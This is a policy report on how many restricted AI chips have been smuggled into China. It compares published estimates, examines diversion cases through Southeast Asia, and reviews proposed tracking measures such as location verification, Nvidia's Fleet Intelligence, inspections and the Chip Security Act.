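Nobody knows how many restricted AI chips have reached China. In April 2026 Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, but said the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Most of the diversion that prosecutors and journalists have described ran through Southeast Asia. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would require exporters to track where advanced chips are.

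### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). It multiplied a likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle. At the median, smuggled chips provided about 10% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers the year before the largest alleged shipments.

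Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025 and counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. It averages two estimates, one based on how chips leave the legal supply chain and the other on how they are resold in China.

Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips starts from alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived. A rough version of its adjustments leaves about 150,000. Epoch AI then assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about 25% of all diversion, which raises the rough total to about 600,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000.

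The detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. The same calculation would give 190,000 diverted chips if investigators had found 80% of them, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI based its 25% figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is little more than an informed guess.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers were active in China in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With adjustments for 2025 and for chips that bypass these sellers, the median estimate is 700,000. The two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they draw on some of the same press investigations.

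Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure into 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI dates this work to April 2025, which is probably an error, because the CNAS report came out that June.

| Estimate | Published | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
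| ChinaTalk | Date uncertain | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These totals cover only hardware that entered China. They leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in Johor or Jakarta.

### Southeast Asia's share

Epoch AI does not divide its total by route, but its list of cases gives some idea of the region's part.

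| Case | H100-equivalents diverted or missing | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's sales to the Bangkok company | 141,000 | Prosecutors have put a figure on only $510 million of the $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | The chips are unaccounted for, and may never have gone to China |
| Singapore's fraud case | 15,600 | Singapore has traced the servers only to Malaysia |
| California exporter using forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore | 1,600 | Epoch AI's count is approximate |
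| Florida case | 126 | These were 400 older A100 chips |

Together these come to about 269,000, or 95% of everything on the list. Southeast Asia's share of all smuggled chips could be different, because two cases make up most of the total and investigators may have looked harder in Southeast Asia than elsewhere.

The Megaspeed figure is the weakest of the large ones. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth $4.6 billion, and C4ADS gives the same dollar value. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's estimate of the number diverted ranges from zero to 50,000. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro case as separate, but prosecutors have since named Megaspeed as a customer for diverted Super Micro servers, so the list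 may count some chips twice.

If every chip in the table reached China, these cases would account for about 41% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Counting only the $510 million of Super Micro servers and the two smaller American cases reduces the share to about 5%.

Customs data offer another way to measure the flow. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling could easily produce such a gap, because a trader has to disguise the servers when they leave Malaysia but has less reason to do so when they arrive in China, where selling the chips is legal.

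The $3.2 billion gap could also have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, so China may count a server built in Penang and sold through Hong Kong as Malaysian, while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The gap is good evidence that something is missing from Malaysia's export figures, but some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips.

### A check from the price of a server

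The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth about $12 million, or $400,000 each. At that price, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment would be 1,275 servers with about 10,200 chips, at eight each.

The estimate of 10,200 chips assumes that the seized servers were typical and that customs valued them correctly. Epoch AI's figures for the same case imply a price of about $250,000 a server, which would mean roughly 16,000 chips. If all 10,200 chips were B200s rather than H100s, they would be equivalent to about 23,000 H100s.

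On these assumptions, the alleged shipments amounted to 1.5% to 3.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Epoch AI's comparisons imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the shipments would have added 1% or 2% to its legal supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 2.8 million, which includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

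10,200 chips is still a lot for a few weeks' work by one group, but it would take about 46 operations of that size to reach Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips. The hardware for that many chips would have cost between $15 billion and $23 billion, depending on which server price is right.

The trade that reporters have uncovered is much smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in about three months of 2025. At that rate, two years of sales would come to $8 billion at black-market prices. Epoch AI's median may well be right, since reporters can't see every sale, but more than half of it rests on assumptions about undetected smuggling. The Malaysian trade gap would cover between a seventh and a fifth of the cost implied by the median.

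None of these estimates extends into 2026. Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but the published accounts of the hearing give no number.

### Timing signals to trusted servers

Most tracing proposals aim to discover that a chip has left its declared location, and the one with the most support in Congress uses the speed of light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how it works. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The longest possible distance is then

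distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip supposedly in Johor responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

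A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because indirect routes and queues also delay internet traffic. The test can therefore show that a chip is not in China, but not that it is. Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be.

Several landmarks together give a more exact position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one method that uses past measurements to find the location that best fits all the delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from Johor, but easily good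 enough to distinguish either from China.

A smuggler might use a private cable to shorten the delay in a chip's reply and make the chip look closer than it is. This could fool a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but the signal can't travel faster than light, so a strict limit on the delay and a nearby landmark server would defeat it. Hacking the landmark server or copying a chip's secret key would be more dangerous, since either could produce a convincing reply from the wrong place.

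Replica servers like those in the Super Micro case would fail the check immediately because they have no key. But the company said its servers were in storage, and a real server in storage can't reply either. Regulators would need to set a deadline for a chip's first reply and treat a missed deadline as a reason to inspect. The check wouldn't detect a false owner as long as the chips weren't moved, and reply times don't show who is using the chips over a network.

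Location verification would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the top of that range is about the value of the 30 servers seized in Malaysia. Fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and a programme limited to Southeast Asia would need far fewer.

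### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

By December 2025 Nvidia had built an optional software update that could show which country a chip was operating in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States, which would use it to confirm the identity and location of their hardware when BIS audits them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to become official partners.

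Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what happens to a customer that refuses. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia's signed identity checks work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Smugglers could therefore prefer servers with older chips until those servers wear out, although researchers have demonstrated a basic form of location checking on the older H100.

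A replica would also fail this check if somebody noticed that the real machine was missing from the reports. False owners are a bigger problem. A front company might not have to install the tool at all if it is American-owned or calls itself a manufacturer or a university instead of a neocloud. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so the main burden on customers is staff time. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it would be collecting evidence against companies that buy its chips.

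### Inspections and returned chips

Inspectors need to switch on only a small number of randomly chosen machines to check a large site. If 10% of the servers there are missing or fake, testing 29 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is. If half are missing or fake, testing five gives a 97% chance.

Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to look for tampered labels and to check the identities of the people who meet them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Live video is cheaper than a visit, but a determined company could stage it or substitute AI-generated footage. An auditor can make faking the video harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

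Even a thorough inspection reveals little about a false owner, because the servers may be real and running while the company's papers hide who paid for them. Inspections are also the most expensive of these methods to repeat, and BIS has too few officers abroad to visit every site often.

Avellar and Grunewald propose an alternative in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace failed chips, about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs, so a few extra removals should not be a great burden. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with a false serial number.

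In this region, the deadline gives a smuggler enough time to fly one chip back from Hong Kong and post it from a Thai address. A request for 30 chips from different servers would be much harder to meet. This kind of check is also harder to apply to Nvidia's rack systems, where the owner would have to remove a board holding several processors.

### A register of owners

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of chip serial numbers and owners, which sellers would update whenever a chip changed hands. Return requests need a record like this to draw from. Malaysia, which has no such record of its own imports, would benefit too if BIS shared the data.

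In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of a GB300 rack in a Shanghai loan document. With the register, an official could have looked up the rack's last declared owner in minutes. But a register contains only what people report. Someone could enter a replica's serial number as easily as a real one, and a front company would be listed as the owner unless somebody checked who controlled it. The proposal acknowledges that covering resales between foreign companies would take cooperation that some governments may not give. Most of the cost would come from getting thousands of resellers to file accurate updates, since the database itself would be simple.

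Neither the register nor the timing checks would show where a server is between the factory and the data centre. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to address this by having the US government certify distributors and require them to use approved logistics companies. These companies would carry digital waybills and report to BIS. An approved carrier would have more to lose by repacking servers in unmarked boxes, as a logistics company allegedly did in the Super Micro case. But the plan would not bind a carrier that a buyer hired after delivery.

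### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking advanced chips after export. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 9 December all three were in the House's final text of the defence bill, which was not yet law but was on track to pass Congress within days (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

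The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses remote access, so it could give the November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers a stronger legal basis. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines and has little direct bearing on smuggling through Southeast Asia.

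The draft Chip Security Act calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, and would allow inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act's effect will therefore depend largely on which methods the Commerce Department chooses. A signed statement from the owner would not have stopped the diversions alleged in Bangkok, where prosecutors say the owner's executives helped prepare false records.

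### Backdoors and kill switches

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his account. But Nvidia now requires its own version of tracking, which makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible.

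Nvidia also objects on security grounds. It wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips, because a hidden way in for the US government could also let in a criminal or a foreign spy. Supporters reply that a location check reveals only a chip's identity and approximate distance, and gives nobody access to the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

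China has raised similar concerns. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese companies that buy chips lawfully have some reason to worry about software that reports to a foreign government, which gives Beijing another argument for buying from Huawei. But Huawei's supply is limited for now. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

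Without a kill switch, someone in Shenzhen with a smuggled server can block its signals and keep using it, and the tracking system would show only that a chip had stopped reporting. *5G CATS (2026)*, a technical paper, criticises both timing checks and Fleet Intelligence for this weakness, and proposes extra hardware that could act against a chip outside its permitted area. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would make smuggled chips much less useful, but it would also give the US government the control over foreign data centres that opponents of the present bill fear.
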